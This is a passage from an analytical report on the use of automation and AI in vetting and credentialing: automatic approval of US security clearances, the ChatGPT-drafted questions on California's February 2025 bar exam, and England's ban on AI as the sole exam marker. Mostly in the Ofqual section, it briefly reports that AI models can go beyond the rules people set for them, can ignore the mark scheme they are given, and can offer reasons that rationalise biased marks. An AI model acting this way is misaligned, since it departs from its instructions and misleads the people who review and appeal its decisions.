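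A better test would be fairly easy to run because the government keeps its old refusals on file. To show with 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than 1% of people who should be refused, researchers would need to take 299 of these files and find that the software stops every one. Collecting that many from new cases would take nearly 1.9 million cases at the rate in the 2020 sample. In 2018, Youpa and colleagues recommended testing the rules on refused and revoked cases.

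They also recommended regular audits and mentioned that the Pentagon used to check a random 1% of automatic approvals. A check that small could reveal a rule that had stopped working altogether but would rarely find an isolated mistake.

### Why a refusal needs reasons and a hearing

Refusing or revoking a clearance takes an adjudicator much more work than approving one. The applicant gets a written statement of reasons and can see the evidence, answer it, bring a lawyer and appear in person.

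These protections grew out of cases in which people lost their livelihoods. In 1953 the Navy withdrew access from William Greene, an engineer and manager at a defence contractor, based on statements from informants he never got to question. He lost his job and had trouble finding another in his field. In 1959 the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't withdraw access in this way without clear authority from Congress or the President. The following year President Eisenhower gave contractors' employees a right to a hearing, and the 1995 executive order guarantees a personal appearance to service members and civilian staff.

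Nobody has a right to a clearance, though. The Supreme Court said so in 1988, in a case about a worker at a submarine base, and added that clearance decisions should err, if they must, on the side of denials. SEAD 4 likewise counts doubts against the applicant.

The law protects applicants through procedures and the country through a decision standard that favors denial. Automatic approval fits the procedures well, because someone who gets a clearance has nothing to contest. It is harder to reconcile with the standard, because the only final mistake the software can make is to approve someone who should have been denied.

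### Which person may hold the hearing

In 2026 the government's lawyers decided that it also mattered whom the person hearing these cases worked for.

A Pentagon memorandum of October 2024 put DCSA in charge of personal appearances for service members and civilian employees. Earl Matthews, general counsel of the Department of War (the administration's current name for the Defense Department), cancelled the programme on 6 February 2026. His memorandum, the Department of War's *Legal Determination* (2026), rests mainly on a phrase in the 1995 order, which provides for an appearance before an authority "other than the investigating entity". DCSA has been the government's main investigating agency since 2019, so it can't also hear appeals against its own investigations.

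The Justice Department agreed in an opinion of 11 May. Assistant Attorney General T. Elliot Gaiser concluded that DCSA is not allowed to hold the hearings because it is an investigating entity, according to ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Legal Opinion Ends DCSA Security Clearance Hearing Program* (2026). He applied the same reasoning to other intelligence organisations that carry out supplementary investigations.

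A senior adjudicator ran each DCSA hearing and the applicant could talk to him, so the process had a human in the loop by any definition. But his own agency had gathered the evidence, and he had good reason to trust his colleagues' work. If Lena Ortiz's file wrongly included the arrest of someone else with her name, an official from outside DCSA would probably be quicker to question the file.

Matthews also wrote that DCSA had failed to allow applicants lawyers and witnesses as the rules required, or to give them the evidence in time. DCSA's *Security Review Proceedings FAQ* told applicants that they could bring a lawyer, so either DCSA did not follow the published rules or the two sides disagree about what the right to a lawyer involves.

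He also objected that the wrong kind of official had been deciding cases. The Constitution requires people who exercise significant government authority to be properly appointed as officers of the United States. Matthews held that only such an officer may decide a case once the applicant has received a statement of reasons. On that view, even a trained and conscientious adjudicator can't decide the case without that appointment, and software could never qualify. The objection doesn't affect automatic approvals, because the software grants those before anyone has written a statement of reasons.

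Matthews declared DCSA's decisions from its own hearings void and sent the cases to the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, a separate part of the Pentagon. Its director must review both the approvals and the refusals. He reopens an approval if there is a reasonable likelihood that it harmed national security. For a refusal, he checks only whether the applicant got due process, so the review doesn't help someone who had a fair hearing but was wrongly refused.

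### Automatic approvals after the June 2026 plan

In June 2026, DCSA published a two-year plan that promises "people will own every trust decision" (DCSA, 2026). It wants "human-derived decisions", with technology to make the work faster. Taken literally, the promise would end automatic approval, because the plan uses "trust decision" to mean adjudication.

The government still uses automatic approval, which it now calls eVetting, and the interagency council in charge of vetting reform is trying to expand its use. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) for January to March describes eVetting as automating the adjudication of cases with "no or low-risk issues". eVetting had just gained rules for moderate-risk public trust jobs, in addition to those for Secret clearances, and people whose cases qualified could start work more than 20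 days sooner.

The next quarter's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) mentions DCSA's plan approvingly and reports that 39 agencies were using eVetting, against a target of 68. The council was aiming for full adoption in October and planned to use eVetting from August for preliminary determinations, which let people start work before the full investigation is finished.

The plan is consistent with the practice if to "own" a decision means to be responsible for it, though not necessarily to make it case by case. The Director of National Intelligence and the head of the government's personnel office approve the rules in advance, and anyone with the file and the rules can predict the result and check it afterwards. An approval under these rules is therefore a human decision by the same standard as a pass on the nursing exam. "Human-derived" may be a deliberate choice of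 words, since a decision can derive from people who never saw the file.

DCSA's newer uses of AI are harder to defend in this way. On 16 June, Mark Nehmer, who works on analytics and innovation at the agency, said it was trying to use AI "to make these little tiny decisions" and then bring the results to a human. That person would get a package of evidence supporting the conclusion a senior analyst would have reached. Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* reports that Nehmer was talking about vetting companies as well as people, and that he didn't say which AI systems DCSA would use.

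The AI might make small decisions, such as whether an arrest record belongs to the applicant or whether a cousin abroad counts as a close contact. If a package depends on ten such decisions and the AI gets each one right 98% of the time, about 18% of packages will contain at least one mistake. An adjudicator could catch some of these mistakes, but only by checking the original records, which would use up much of the time the AI had saved.

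If the AI attaches a stranger's arrest to Lena's file and an adjudicator proposes to refuse her, she will read about the arrest in the statement of reasons and can prove it isn't hers. But if the AI mistakes Lena's own arrest for someone else's and leaves it out, the adjudicator sees a clean package and approves it.

The DCSA's *NBIS Adjudication One Sheet* (2022), an advertisement for the agency's case-management software, says the software frees staff for their core job of "validating and approving the clearance decision". On an ordinary reading, a decision already exists when they start. That comes close to presenting nominal review as a selling point, though DCSA may only have meant that staff would spend less time collecting documents.

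AI could also change automatic approval without anyone changing the rules. PERSEREC (2019) found in a preliminary experiment that language-processing software could predict criminal history from the text of an investigation with some reliability. Baweja and colleagues suggest using similar software to assess whether a discrepancy in an employment record is serious. If a learned model fills in the "police record" field and a fixed rule approves everyone with "none" there, the model's entry determines who is approved, even though the rule is still simple and public officials approved that rule.

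The Pentagon has recently been more cautious about using AI to detect lies. It had been developing tools to analyse text, voices and faces for signs of trustworthiness, but scientists and lawyers objected that such tools lack scientific support. DCSA then said that its current polygraph research includes no generative AI, large language models, or facial or vocal analysis, according to Military Times' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026). The agency didn't address other models for spotting "deceptive speech", and budget documents still list money for scoring algorithms and decision aids. In July an official had called such AI a force multiplier for human investigators, not a replacement. But an adjudicator who reads that an applicant scored as deceptive might find it hard to approve him, even with full authority to.

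### Whether it makes sense to automate only approvals

Other institutions also require people to handle adverse decisions. NCCA requires a person to lead the review of such decisions, and Canada's visa triage software can speed an application towards approval but cannot refuse it. There are good reasons for this, most of which concern the applicant.

Only a refused applicant has a grievance. If the software is too strict, the applicant waits longer and a person corrects the mistake. Clean files are also easier to decide than troubled ones, because the hard part of SEAD 4 is weighing bad facts against good ones. Letting software approve clean files gives adjudicators more time for applicants whose careers depend on a careful reading.

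As with licensing boards, the public has more to lose from a wrong approval, which can expose secrets and the people they protect, than from a wrong refusal, which deprives the government of one employee. If human review were mainly meant to protect those people, it would make more sense for humans to check every approval and let the software refuse applicants.

Suppose Paul Kerr, another invented applicant, owes a private lender $60,000 from gambling. The debt doesn't appear on his credit report, and he leaves it off the questionnaire. The software approves him at once, while Lena, who admits to everything, waits for an adjudicator. This seems like a strong argument against automatic approval, since part of the test compares applicants' own answers with the answers the government hopes for.

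But an adjudicator would read the same questionnaire and credit report, and would probably approve Paul too. A better investigation, such as an interview with someone who knew about the gambling, might have stopped him. Spies got through when people made all these decisions. Ana Montes was already working for Cuban intelligence when the Defense Intelligence Agency hired her in 1985, and she spied for sixteen years.

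The cost of automating an approval is therefore the harm done by people whom an adjudicator *would* have stopped and the software doesn't. For truly clean files this is probably very small. The 2020 figures offer some support, since people found a reason to object to only one of 6,331 Secret-level applicants. If adjudicators refuse almost nobody at this level, software can't approve many more people than they do. (The figures may understate what adjudicators contribute, because people with something to hide might not apply if they expect someone to read their answers.)

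Whether a very small number of wrongful approvals is acceptable depends on the damage they do. If each human review costs $150 in staff time and delay, automating 10,000 approvals saves $1.5 million. If that lets through one person whom an adjudicator would have refused, automation is worthwhile if such people do $500,000 of damage on average, but not if they do $10 million. The average is hard to estimate because most people who shouldn't have a clearance never betray anything, so it depends heavily on a few disasters.

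The 2020 test doesn't settle the question either. The loosest rules approved 787 Secret-level files without a known mistake. Even if those files had been a random sample, which they weren't, that result would be compatible with up to about 38 mistakes per 10,000 approvals. At that rate, automation would save money only if the average mistake caused less than roughly $40,000 in damage.

The case for automatic approval also weakens as the rules loosen. Youpa and colleagues described a system for clean files, in which even a wrong graduation date sent the applicant to a person. The council now describes a system for cases with no issues or only low-risk ones. Deciding which issues are low-risk is part of the weighing that SEAD 4 assigns to adjudicators, although officials can do some of it in advance by writing a rule. Because adjudicators approve nearly everyone, researchers who test a looser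 rule will probably find that adjudicators approved nearly everyone it would let through. That finding would support almost any loosening, even a dangerous one.

People also have fewer chances to notice a mistake later. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, and relies on continuous vetting, in which automated checks look for new arrests, debts and other warning signs. Continuous vetting is better for problems that arise after approval, since the government may learn of an arrest within days instead of years. It helps less with a fact that was in the original file and passed the rules. Someone like Paul, whose records show no new warning signs, might keep his clearance for many years before any official reads his file.

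The government could reduce the risk to the public without losing the savings. Besides testing the rules on past refusals, it could insert invented files with known problems and see whether the software stops them, much as airports send testers through security with fake weapons. It could also have adjudicators read a larger share of the files that pass because of a recently loosened rule. It also needs reliable data, and GAO, Congress's audit agency, has recommended that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence set up a process to assess whether agencies' clearance data are reliable.

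The arrangement also hurts applicants, because software that can't refuse a clearance can still delay it. The flags for foreign relatives fall mostly on immigrants and their children. A company that needs a radio technician next month may give Lena's job to someone whose family was born in the United States. Without an adverse decision, she would get no statement of reasons and have nothing to appeal.

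## The California bar exam of February 2025

California's Supreme Court, not software, decided who became a lawyer after the state's bar exam of February 2025, and it also set the passing score. A contractor had used ChatGPT much earlier in the process, to draft 29 of the 200 multiple-choice questions. The justices didn't know this when candidates sat the exam.

The State Bar of California runs the exam. Its admissions office does the daily work, its Committee of Bar Examiners decides what the exam covers and how to grade it, and its Board of Trustees governs the organisation. The February exam went so badly that the legislature ordered an audit, which the California State Auditor published in July 2026 as *The February 2025 Bar Exam*.

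### Six months to write an exam

The trouble began with money. The State Bar expected the fund that pays for its exams to be insolvent by the end of 2026, and letting people take the exam at home would save on halls and proctors. In May 2024 it estimated that the two exams of 2025 would cost $4.4 million if candidates could choose between home and a test centre, compared with $8.4 million in person. (In the end the February exam alone cost $5.1 million, and refunds and fee waivers cost at least another $4 million in lost revenue.)

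But California had been using multiple-choice questions from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which doesn't allow its material in remote exams. The State Bar therefore needed 200 questions from another source.

The State Bar chose Kaplan, a test-preparation company, to write the new questions. A copyright warning from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) delayed the contract, and the two sides signed on 9 August 2024, about six months before the exam. The NCBE can take up to three years to develop its questions. The State Bar could have returned to the NCBE's questions by ordering them before 1 November, but it didn't try out its own until 8 November, so it gave up this backup before it had any evidence that the new questions worked.

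The contract also didn't specify which topics Kaplan had to cover within each subject. In contracts, torts and criminal law, the State Bar relied partly on questions from its exam for first-year law students, which leaves out several topics that the bar exam needs, such as the Fourth Amendment's limits on police searches. The admissions office noticed the omissions in October and assumed that Kaplan had no time to help.

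The State Bar of California turned instead to ACS Ventures, the company it paid for psychometric advice. ACS had already drafted 14 questions for the November trial, and on 30 October a manager emailed to ask for more. ACS wrote prompts on the missing topics, entered them into ChatGPT and edited the results into a standard structure. It didn't check whether the questions were accurate, biased or suitable for new lawyers, according to the State Bar's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, filed in April 2025.

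State law prohibits the non-lawyers on the Committee of Bar Examiners from helping to draft bar exam questions, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 47 (Umberg)*. The same committee's *AB 1651 (Dixon)* (2026) says the people at ACS who used ChatGPT weren't lawyers either, but the rule covered only committee members.

Nobody now at the State Bar can identify who decided to ask ACS for questions. The director of admissions at the time had discussed AI with ACS, but neither she nor her staff told the executive director, the Committee or the Board. Kaplan's contract had terms on the use of AI, but ACS's had none and didn't cover writing questions. The California State Auditor doesn't object to using AI for this work, and the Supreme Court had recommended in October 2024 that the State Bar look into it. The failure was that staff made a large change to the exam without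 telling the people responsible for it.

### How people checked the questions

The State Bar had experts review the AI-drafted questions, as NCCA asks the programmes it accredits to do. Panels of lawyers and law teachers read all 200 questions without knowing who had written them. A legal expert then edited them, and the admissions office approved every one.

Each step had weaknesses. The admissions office found many of its 17 panellists through personal contacts and had no written standard for their qualifications. The NCBE has 14 independent experts, two for each subject on the exam, but California had one general expert for all seven subjects. Staff put 23 questions he hadn't seen on the exam. These had done well in the November trial, and staff wanted to leave them unedited so that the trial's statistics would still apply.

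Twelve days before the exam, the expert finally reviewed all 200 questions. He found 60 that needed corrections to wording or grammar, and another six that might be wrong about the law. Staff corrected none of them, because they had already printed the materials and loaded the questions onto the testing platform. The State Bar later told the Supreme Court that at least one expert had reviewed every question before the exam. That is true only if this review counts, and it was nominal, however carefully the expert read, because it came too late to change anything. Axios' *California bar exam's AI scandal sets stage for high-stakes retake* (2025) reports that the executive director, Leah Wilson, also acknowledged that nobody had copy-edited the questions and said she learned of some typos from Reddit.

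After the exam, the State Bar removed 29 questions from scoring. The panels had raised concerns about only 17 of them. The expert had seen 25 of the 29 in his first review and approved them all after making his own edits. In his final review, he found nothing wrong with 16 of the 29.

That is a poor record, though the comparison is a little harsh. ACS removed some sound questions only to balance the subjects, and it is hard to tell from reading a question that it will be too easy. A fairer test is whether reviewers flagged the removed questions more often than the rest. According to the auditor's figures for the expert's final review, and leaving aside the six legally doubtful questions, he wanted wording changes in 7 of the other 23 removed questions (30%) and in 53 of the 171 that counted (31%). His wording corrections therefore did not predict which questions would be removed, and 53 questions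 with known wording flaws counted towards people's scores.

His checks on the law were more valuable, because statistics can't replace them. Two of the six doubtful questions had performed among the best in November. If a question relies on a rule that a court has since changed, well-prepared candidates may still pick the outdated answer that the examiners expect, and the question's statistics will look excellent.

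### How the AI-drafted questions performed

After the exam, ACS found performance problems in 40 of the 200 questions. The most common was low or negative discrimination, which affected 23. Discrimination measures whether people who did well on the whole exam also did better on a particular question. A value near zero means the question hardly separates strong candidates from weak ones, and a negative value means weaker candidates were more likely to get it right. Other questions were too hard or too easy, or had wrong answers that almost nobody chose.

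The figures below come from the California State Auditor and the State Bar's petition.

| | Drafted by ACS with AI | Written by Kaplan | From the first-year exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the exam | 29 | 117 | 54 |
| With performance problems | 13 (45%) | 19 (16%) | 8 (15%) |
| Removed from scoring | 6 (21%) | 17 (15%) | 6 (11%) |
| Removed for negative discrimination | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Scored | 23 | 100 | 48 |
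| Average share of correct answers, scored questions | 70% | 66% | 63% |
| Average discrimination, scored questions | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The AI-drafted questions were almost three times as likely as the others to have a problem, and chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. The smaller gap in removals could easily be chance. On one AI-drafted criminal law question, half of the candidates chose the same wrong answer and only 34% chose the one marked correct. The candidates who chose the marked answer tended to do worse on the exam as a whole.

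The State Bar still scored 19 of the 40 problem questions, because it needed to cover every topic and judged that they didn't make the exam less reliable. Seven of those 19 were AI-drafted, so about 30% of the scored AI-drafted questions had a known problem, compared with about 8% of the other scored questions.

The February exam doesn't show that AI is bad at writing exam questions. AI drafted none of the six legally doubtful questions; four came from Kaplan and two from the first-year exam. In the November trial, 11 of the 14 AI-drafted questions (79%) did well enough to be reused, compared with 24 of Kaplan's 35 (69%). Nearly half of the AI-drafted questions in February covered criminal law and procedure, including topics that the first-year exam leaves out, and these may be hard to test well.

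The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of using AI. Kaplan's attorneys wrote and edited their questions over several rounds, then revised them again when the panels asked for changes, while ACS submitted lightly edited output from the ChatGPT of late 2024. A lawyer with a current model and time to rewrite its output would probably do much better.

### The contractor's two roles

ACS designed the review process and ran the panels that judged its own questions. After the exam, it analysed how every question performed and chose which ones would count. It also recommended the passing score.

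The published figures don't show that ACS favoured its own work. It dropped all 17 questions with negative discrimination, including six of its own, and that rule left no room for favouritism. It then used its judgement to remove eight more and reach the planned 175, none of them its own. One of the eight was a first-year contracts question that met all of the published statistical targets, with 66% of candidates answering correctly and a discrimination of 0.23, but an AI-drafted criminal law question with a discrimination of 0.03 stayed in.

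The choice may have been innocent, since ACS was trying to keep 25 questions in each subject and these two were in different subjects. But ACS had a reason to want its own questions kept, and nobody independent made the choice. The auditor describes the problem as a risk of *perceived* conflicts of interest and recommends separating the roles. The State Bar agreed.

### Crashes, proctors and the pass rate

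The pass rate rose from about 36% to about 65% after the State Bar adjusted the scoring. The auditor attributes the adjustments to technical and administrative failures at the exam, not to the AI-drafted questions. The company Meazure Learning ran the exam on its online platform.

Of the nearly 2,700 candidates who answered a survey question about technical problems, 53% reported crashes and 57% reported freezes. More than two-thirds said copy and paste didn't work, and nearly 1,100 candidates said proctors seemed untrained. Participants had reported many of the same problems after the November trial. Meazure blamed their computers and lack of preparation. The State Bar responded by raising the technical requirements and holding a mock exam, but it didn't test the platform itself.

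The Committee of Bar Examiners wanted to compensate candidates for the disruption, but ACS couldn't reliably tell which candidates it had affected or how badly. The Committee therefore decided to lower the passing score for everyone.

Panels of lawyers and law teachers had first estimated a minimally competent lawyer's score at 647 points. Their standard for the written half would have passed only 1.8% of candidates if that half had counted alone. ACS's psychometrician instead recommended 560, to reproduce the pass rates of earlier February exams. The Committee reduced this to 534 because of the disruption, and the Supreme Court adopted that number on 2 May 2025. The larger cut, from 647 to 560, therefore came from preferring past pass rates to the panels' view of competence and had nothing to do with the crashes.

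The Court also let ACS estimate scores for missing answers. For multiple-choice questions, ACS used the Rasch model, which the nursing exam also uses. ACS estimated a candidate's ability from the questions she had answered, then calculated how likely she would have been to answer each blank one correctly. To qualify, candidates had to have answered at least 114 of the 171 scored questions. The State Bar counted 382 qualifying candidates, 205 of whom had left only one question blank.

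For 45 candidates with missing essays, a related model assigned the score each was most likely to have earned, given their other written work. Neither model included the reason an answer was missing, so someone who ran out of time was treated the same as someone whose screen froze.

After the results came out, the Committee made two more changes to the written section, which includes a longer practical task called the performance test.

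| Adjustment | Who decided | Pass rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | | about 36% |
| Lower passing score, and estimates for missing answers | The Committee recommended both and the Supreme Court approved them | about 58% |
| Higher of two graders' scores instead of the average | The Committee alone | 63.4% |
| Essay results used to raise lower performance test scores | The Committee agreed and the Supreme Court approved | 65.3% |

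Of the 4,231 people who took the exam, roughly 1,240 passed because of these changes. Some were surely competent people whom the crashes had hurt, while others had little trouble on the day and faced a lower standard. The State Bar noted that the average score on the first reading of the written answers was about ten points higher than in the previous two Februaries. This suggests the candidates were no weaker than usual, but it hardly explains a pass rate almost double the usual rate.

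California law makes protecting the public the State Bar's highest priority, yet these remedies all favoured candidates. This is understandable, because the candidates had been wronged and could say so, but future clients of any unfit lawyer from this group had no way to object.

### What the final decision could not repair

The justices adopted the passing score three days after the State Bar filed its petition. They could have chosen another number or ordered a new exam. But they couldn't replace a badly written question after people had taken the exam, or find out what a candidate would have written if her screen hadn't frozen. Removing a bad question from the scoring only partly repairs the harm, because a candidate who spent five minutes choosing between two defensible answers had less time for the other questions.

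People made the final decisions on admission, so a rule requiring them to do so would have changed nothing. The quality of those decisions depended on work that staff and contractors had done months earlier and that nobody had properly checked. NCCA's broad list of essential certification decisions fits this case better than such a rule because it includes exam development.

Checking questions is also an efficient use of human attention, because one bad question affects every candidate. A second expert spending half an hour on each of the 200 questions would have needed 100 hours, or less than a minute and a half per candidate. The Committee has since approved a plan to recruit 21 experts, three for each subject. Since November 2025 the State Bar has also required its Board's approval before anyone uses AI to draft bar exam questions.

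### Two disclosure laws

The Supreme Court ordered the State Bar to go back to the NCBE's multiple-choice questions for July 2025. The legislature responded to the use of AI by requiring disclosure.

SB 253 (2025) requires the Committee of Bar Examiners to give notice if AI is used to create questions or to grade the exam. Bar examiners have been researching AI grading. The law doesn't ban either use or specify how far ahead the notice must come. Its other provisions might have done more to prevent the February failures. The Committee must now give 18 months' notice before changing who supplies the multiple-choice questions and two years' notice before allowing a remote exam. The State Bar signed its contract with Kaplan six months before the exam, so it couldn't have kept to its timetable under these rules.

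The governor signed AB 1651 in August 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2028. The State Bar must then announce on its website, 60 days before an exam, any AI-generated content in the questions, answer keys or scoring rubrics, and label study materials that contain such content. The bill's author wanted transparency without a ban, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1651 (Dixon)* (2026).

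The duty applies even if a person has reviewed or revised the content. People had reviewed all 29 of the AI-drafted questions on the February 2025 exam, so an exception for reviewed content would have exempted all of them.

However, the law covers only content the State Bar develops or explicitly requests. The State Bar had objected that it wouldn't know whether outside suppliers had used AI, and according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill's author narrowed it in response. The State Bar has since recommended adopting the NCBE's new national exam from July 2028. If the Supreme Court agrees, AB 1651 probably won't apply to the NCBE's questions, although SB 253's broader notice requirement might.

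Both laws also depend on the right people knowing that someone has used AI. In 2024 the Committee, which would have had to notify candidates under SB 253, didn't know. Even an accurate notice might not have helped candidates much. The State Bar could truthfully have told them that ChatGPT had drafted some of the questions and that lawyers and law teachers had reviewed them all, which would have sounded reassuring.

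## England's rule against AI as the only marker of an exam

AI drafted some of the questions on California's exam, but people graded the written answers. In September 2023, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, barred the organisations that award qualifications from using AI as the only marker of a student's work.

The rule covers school and vocational qualifications, so it mostly affects teenagers, apprentices and adults changing career. Some 240 organisations issue about 11 million certificates a year (Ofqual, 2024). Most of these don't entitle the holder to practise a profession, though other authorities designate some of the qualifications as a licence to practise. The rule matters to licensing boards mainly because Ofqual has published its reasons at length. A board that wants a model to mark essays or a recorded crane test faces the same difficulty, because somebody has to judge the quality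 of the work, which no answer key can do.

### What Ofqual forbids and why

Ofqual bars AI as the only marker because its regulations require human judgement in marking and because AI might be biased, inaccurate or impossible to explain. The requirement for human judgement comes from the definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", quoted in Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*.

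Read literally, the rule would also stop a computer from marking multiple-choice questions. Ofqual avoids this by not counting a system as AI if experts clearly set its marking rules and it can't go beyond them. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Williamson (2026) adds that the academic judgement in a multiple-choice exam goes into writing the question and the key, so the marking needs none. The defence of the nursing exam's fixed rule was much the same. The formula for simulated patients in the US medical exam would again be a borderline case.

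Better AI would weaken the second reason but not the first, since even a perfect model isn't a person. Ofqual seems undecided about which reason matters more. In 2024 it said it would need more evidence to be sure that AI was suitable as a sole marker, which implies that enough evidence might change its mind, though it would then have to rewrite the definition too.

Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) describes AI as "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. The chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told MPs in January 2026 that AI still makes mistakes and is hard to challenge, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*. He was happy for it to look for unexpected patterns in examiners' marking. Dyson's *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (2026) reports that he added, in remarks prepared for a speech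 that July, that AI can go beyond the rules people set for it in cases nobody anticipated.

The claim about readiness is the weaker part of Ofqual's case. Many of the marking studies that Williamson cites tested GPT-4, GPT-4o or older systems. Far more capable models have come out since, though the difficulty of explaining a mark has changed less.

NCCA's guidance singles out adverse decisions, but Ofqual's rule covers favourable ones too, so a student whom a model would have marked too generously also gets a human marker.

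### The formula that set grades in 2020

Three years before the rule, Ofqual had used a formula to set students' grades. The pandemic closed schools in spring 2020, and the government cancelled the summer exams. For each student in each subject, schools sent in the grade her teachers thought she would have got and her rank among her classmates.

For A levels, the exams English students take at 18, the formula started with the grads that the school's earlier students had got in the subject. It adjusted these if the new students had done better or worse in previous exams than the earlier ones. Then it assigned the resulting grades to the new students in rank order. Suppose 10% of a school's chemistry students usually got an A, and this year's 20 students looked about as able as earlier ones. The top two got As and the third got a B, even if her teachers had put her down for an A and she would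 have earned it.

Ofqual used the teachers' grades for very small classes, where there was too little data for reliable statistics, and gave those grades some weight in slightly larger classes. Small classes were more common in private schools, so private school students more often kept a generous grade from their teachers.

The formula lowered about 39% of the teachers' A-level grades, mostly by one grade. Not all of these reductions were necessarily wrong, since teachers had been optimistic and some grades had to come down for the results to resemble those of other years. But the formula had almost no information about which students deserved the reduction. After protests and threats of legal action, Ofqual and the government abandoned the formula on 17 August, four days after the results came out. Students got the teachers' grade or the formula's, whichever was higher. The share of A-level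 entries graded A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to about 38%.

As in California, the remedy favoured the people who could complain. Students from other years had no say, though they would compete with the students who received those grades for university places and jobs.

The statistical formula used in 2020 had no exams to mark, because nobody had sat any, so the later rule against AI as the only marker wouldn't obviously have covered it. The formula was about as easy to predict and check as the nursing exam's rule. But the nursing rule uses the candidate's own answers, while a student's grade in 2020 depended heavily on how earlier students at her school had done. Under the argument for individual justice, that kind of treatment is wrong.

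Williamson mentions the episode only briefly, as evidence that people react strongly when someone changes the terms on which they earn qualifications. She also cites the assessment researcher Newton's explanation that people tolerate random marking errors better than bias because they value exams as an alternative to nepotism and bribery. This fits the episode well, because the formula's errors followed the school's history, whereas a tired examiner's slip could affect any student. A model that consistently undermarked one group of students would probably provoke the same anger, even if it made fewer errors than examiners do.

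### Which systems can explain a mark

Williamson distinguishes five kinds of AI marking system, which differ in ways that matter to a student who wants to know why she got 11 out of 20.

| System | Where the mark comes from | Can experts fully explain it? | Does the same answer always get the same mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Experts write down which answers earn credit | Yes | Yes |
| Feature-based model | A formula weighs features that designers chose, such as vocabulary, to match human marks | Yes | Yes |
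| Neural network trained on marked answers | The network finds its own patterns in the answers | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuned language model | A general model gets extra training on marked answers | No | Not necessarily |
| Prompted language model | A general model receives the mark scheme as an instruction | No | Not necessarily |

The last kind, a prompted model, suits English exams best in practice because it doesn't need marked answers for training. Exam boards write new papers for each session and almost never try the questions out first, so they have no marked answers on which to train the middle three kinds. But a prompted model is also among the hardest to explain, and it may not follow the mark scheme it is given.

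AI-only marking may also save less than it seems to. Schneider and colleagues, whom Williamson cites, recommend checking an automated marker on every new exam, because accuracy on one set of questions may not carry over to the next. For that check, people still have to mark many of the new answers.

A language model can produce reasons for a mark, but they may have little to do with how it arrived at the mark. According to one study of GPT-4, its explanations could be rationalisations of scores that were actually based on some bias. This is a serious problem for appeals, because a student who disputes the stated reason may be arguing with something that didn't affect the result.

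Ofqual also requires marking to take account of all the evidence Ofqual permits. Williamson points out that without further investigation a board couldn't tell whether a model had ignored the second half of an essay. A board could test this by deleting the second half of some essays and checking whether the marks fell. That would show what the model usually does, but not what it did with a particular student's essay.

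Some philosophers think this holds AI to an unfair standard because, as Huq argued, human minds are opaque too. Williamson cites Maclure's reply that AI should be compared with institutions, not individual minds. Exam boards train examiners, have them practise on the same answers and monitor their marks because they know that individuals are unreliable. This is a good point about human marking, but it supports a ban on AI less than it seems to, because a board could monitor a model in much the same way and test it on far more answers than any examiner would mark.

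### Why agreement with examiners isn't enough

The usual evidence for an AI marker is that its marks agree with human ones. Williamson argues that this agreement can't establish validity (whether the marks measure what the qualification is supposed to measure).

If better history students tend to write longer essays, a model that mostly rewards length would agree with examiners quite well in a trial. Once students found out, they would pad their essays, and the agreement would collapse. The trial couldn't have revealed this, because the students who wrote those essays didn't know what the model rewarded. Researchers have found weaknesses of this sort in older language models, which gave overly high scores to essays with shuffled words and to fluent nonsense on the right topic.

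Judging a model by its agreement with examiners also assumes that the examiners are right. If they undervalue an unusual but good argument, a model that copies them perfectly will too.

The remaining disagreements may still do harm. Examiners often differ because of personal quirks, which partly cancel out across a student's papers, but a model can consistently mark one kind of student higher or lower than examiners would. Johnson and Zhang (2024), whom Williamson cites, found that GPT-4o was better at predicting the ethnicity of an essay's writer than the essay's score. They also found differences between groups in its marking, and couldn't work out which aspects of the essays caused them.

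### How closely models match examiners on professional work

Agreement is still worth measuring, because a model that fails this test probably isn't worth testing further. Researchers often use a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two markers) / (average squared difference if their marks were paired at random)

Perfect agreement scores 1, and agreement no better than chance scores 0. Because the measure squares each disagreement, one disagreement of three marks counts as much as nine disagreements of one mark.

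Kappa depends on how much the students' answers vary in quality, as well as on how closely the markers agree. If two markers' average squared difference is 1, and pairing their marks at random would give 10, kappa is 0.9. If the same markers agree just as closely on a class whose answers are about equally good, so that random pairing would give 2, kappa falls to 0.5.

*GradeLegal* (2026) tested 27 language models on grading German law students' answers in public and criminal law. The researchers gave the models progressively more help, such as a sample solution and a grading rubric. With both, the best agreement with expert graders reached 0.91 in public law but only 0.60 in criminal law. Combining several models improved on the best single one by up to 0.15. The researchers intended the grading for practice and feedback, although they note that Germany has too few qualified graders and that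 grades in its state law exams strongly affect careers. A board that tested a model only on public law would greatly overestimate how well it marks criminal law.

*Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring* reports a study of clinical skills in which 92 fourth-year medical students each spoke to a simulated patient for 15 minutes about a fever, a cough or diarrhoea. DeepSeek-V3 scored their history-taking and communication out of 100, as did ten faculty members who couldn't see its scores. The average gap was small, at 3.11 points, but agreement on a measure closely related to kappa was only 0.51, partly because the students performed so similarly. The middle half of the faculty's scores lay between 91 and 95, so a three-point gap could easily change the order of two students.

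If the pass mark were 60, such gaps would rarely matter. But faculty gave three-quarters of the students about 91 or more, so the study provides little evidence on whether the model would recognise someone who ought to fail, which is what a licensing board would care about most.

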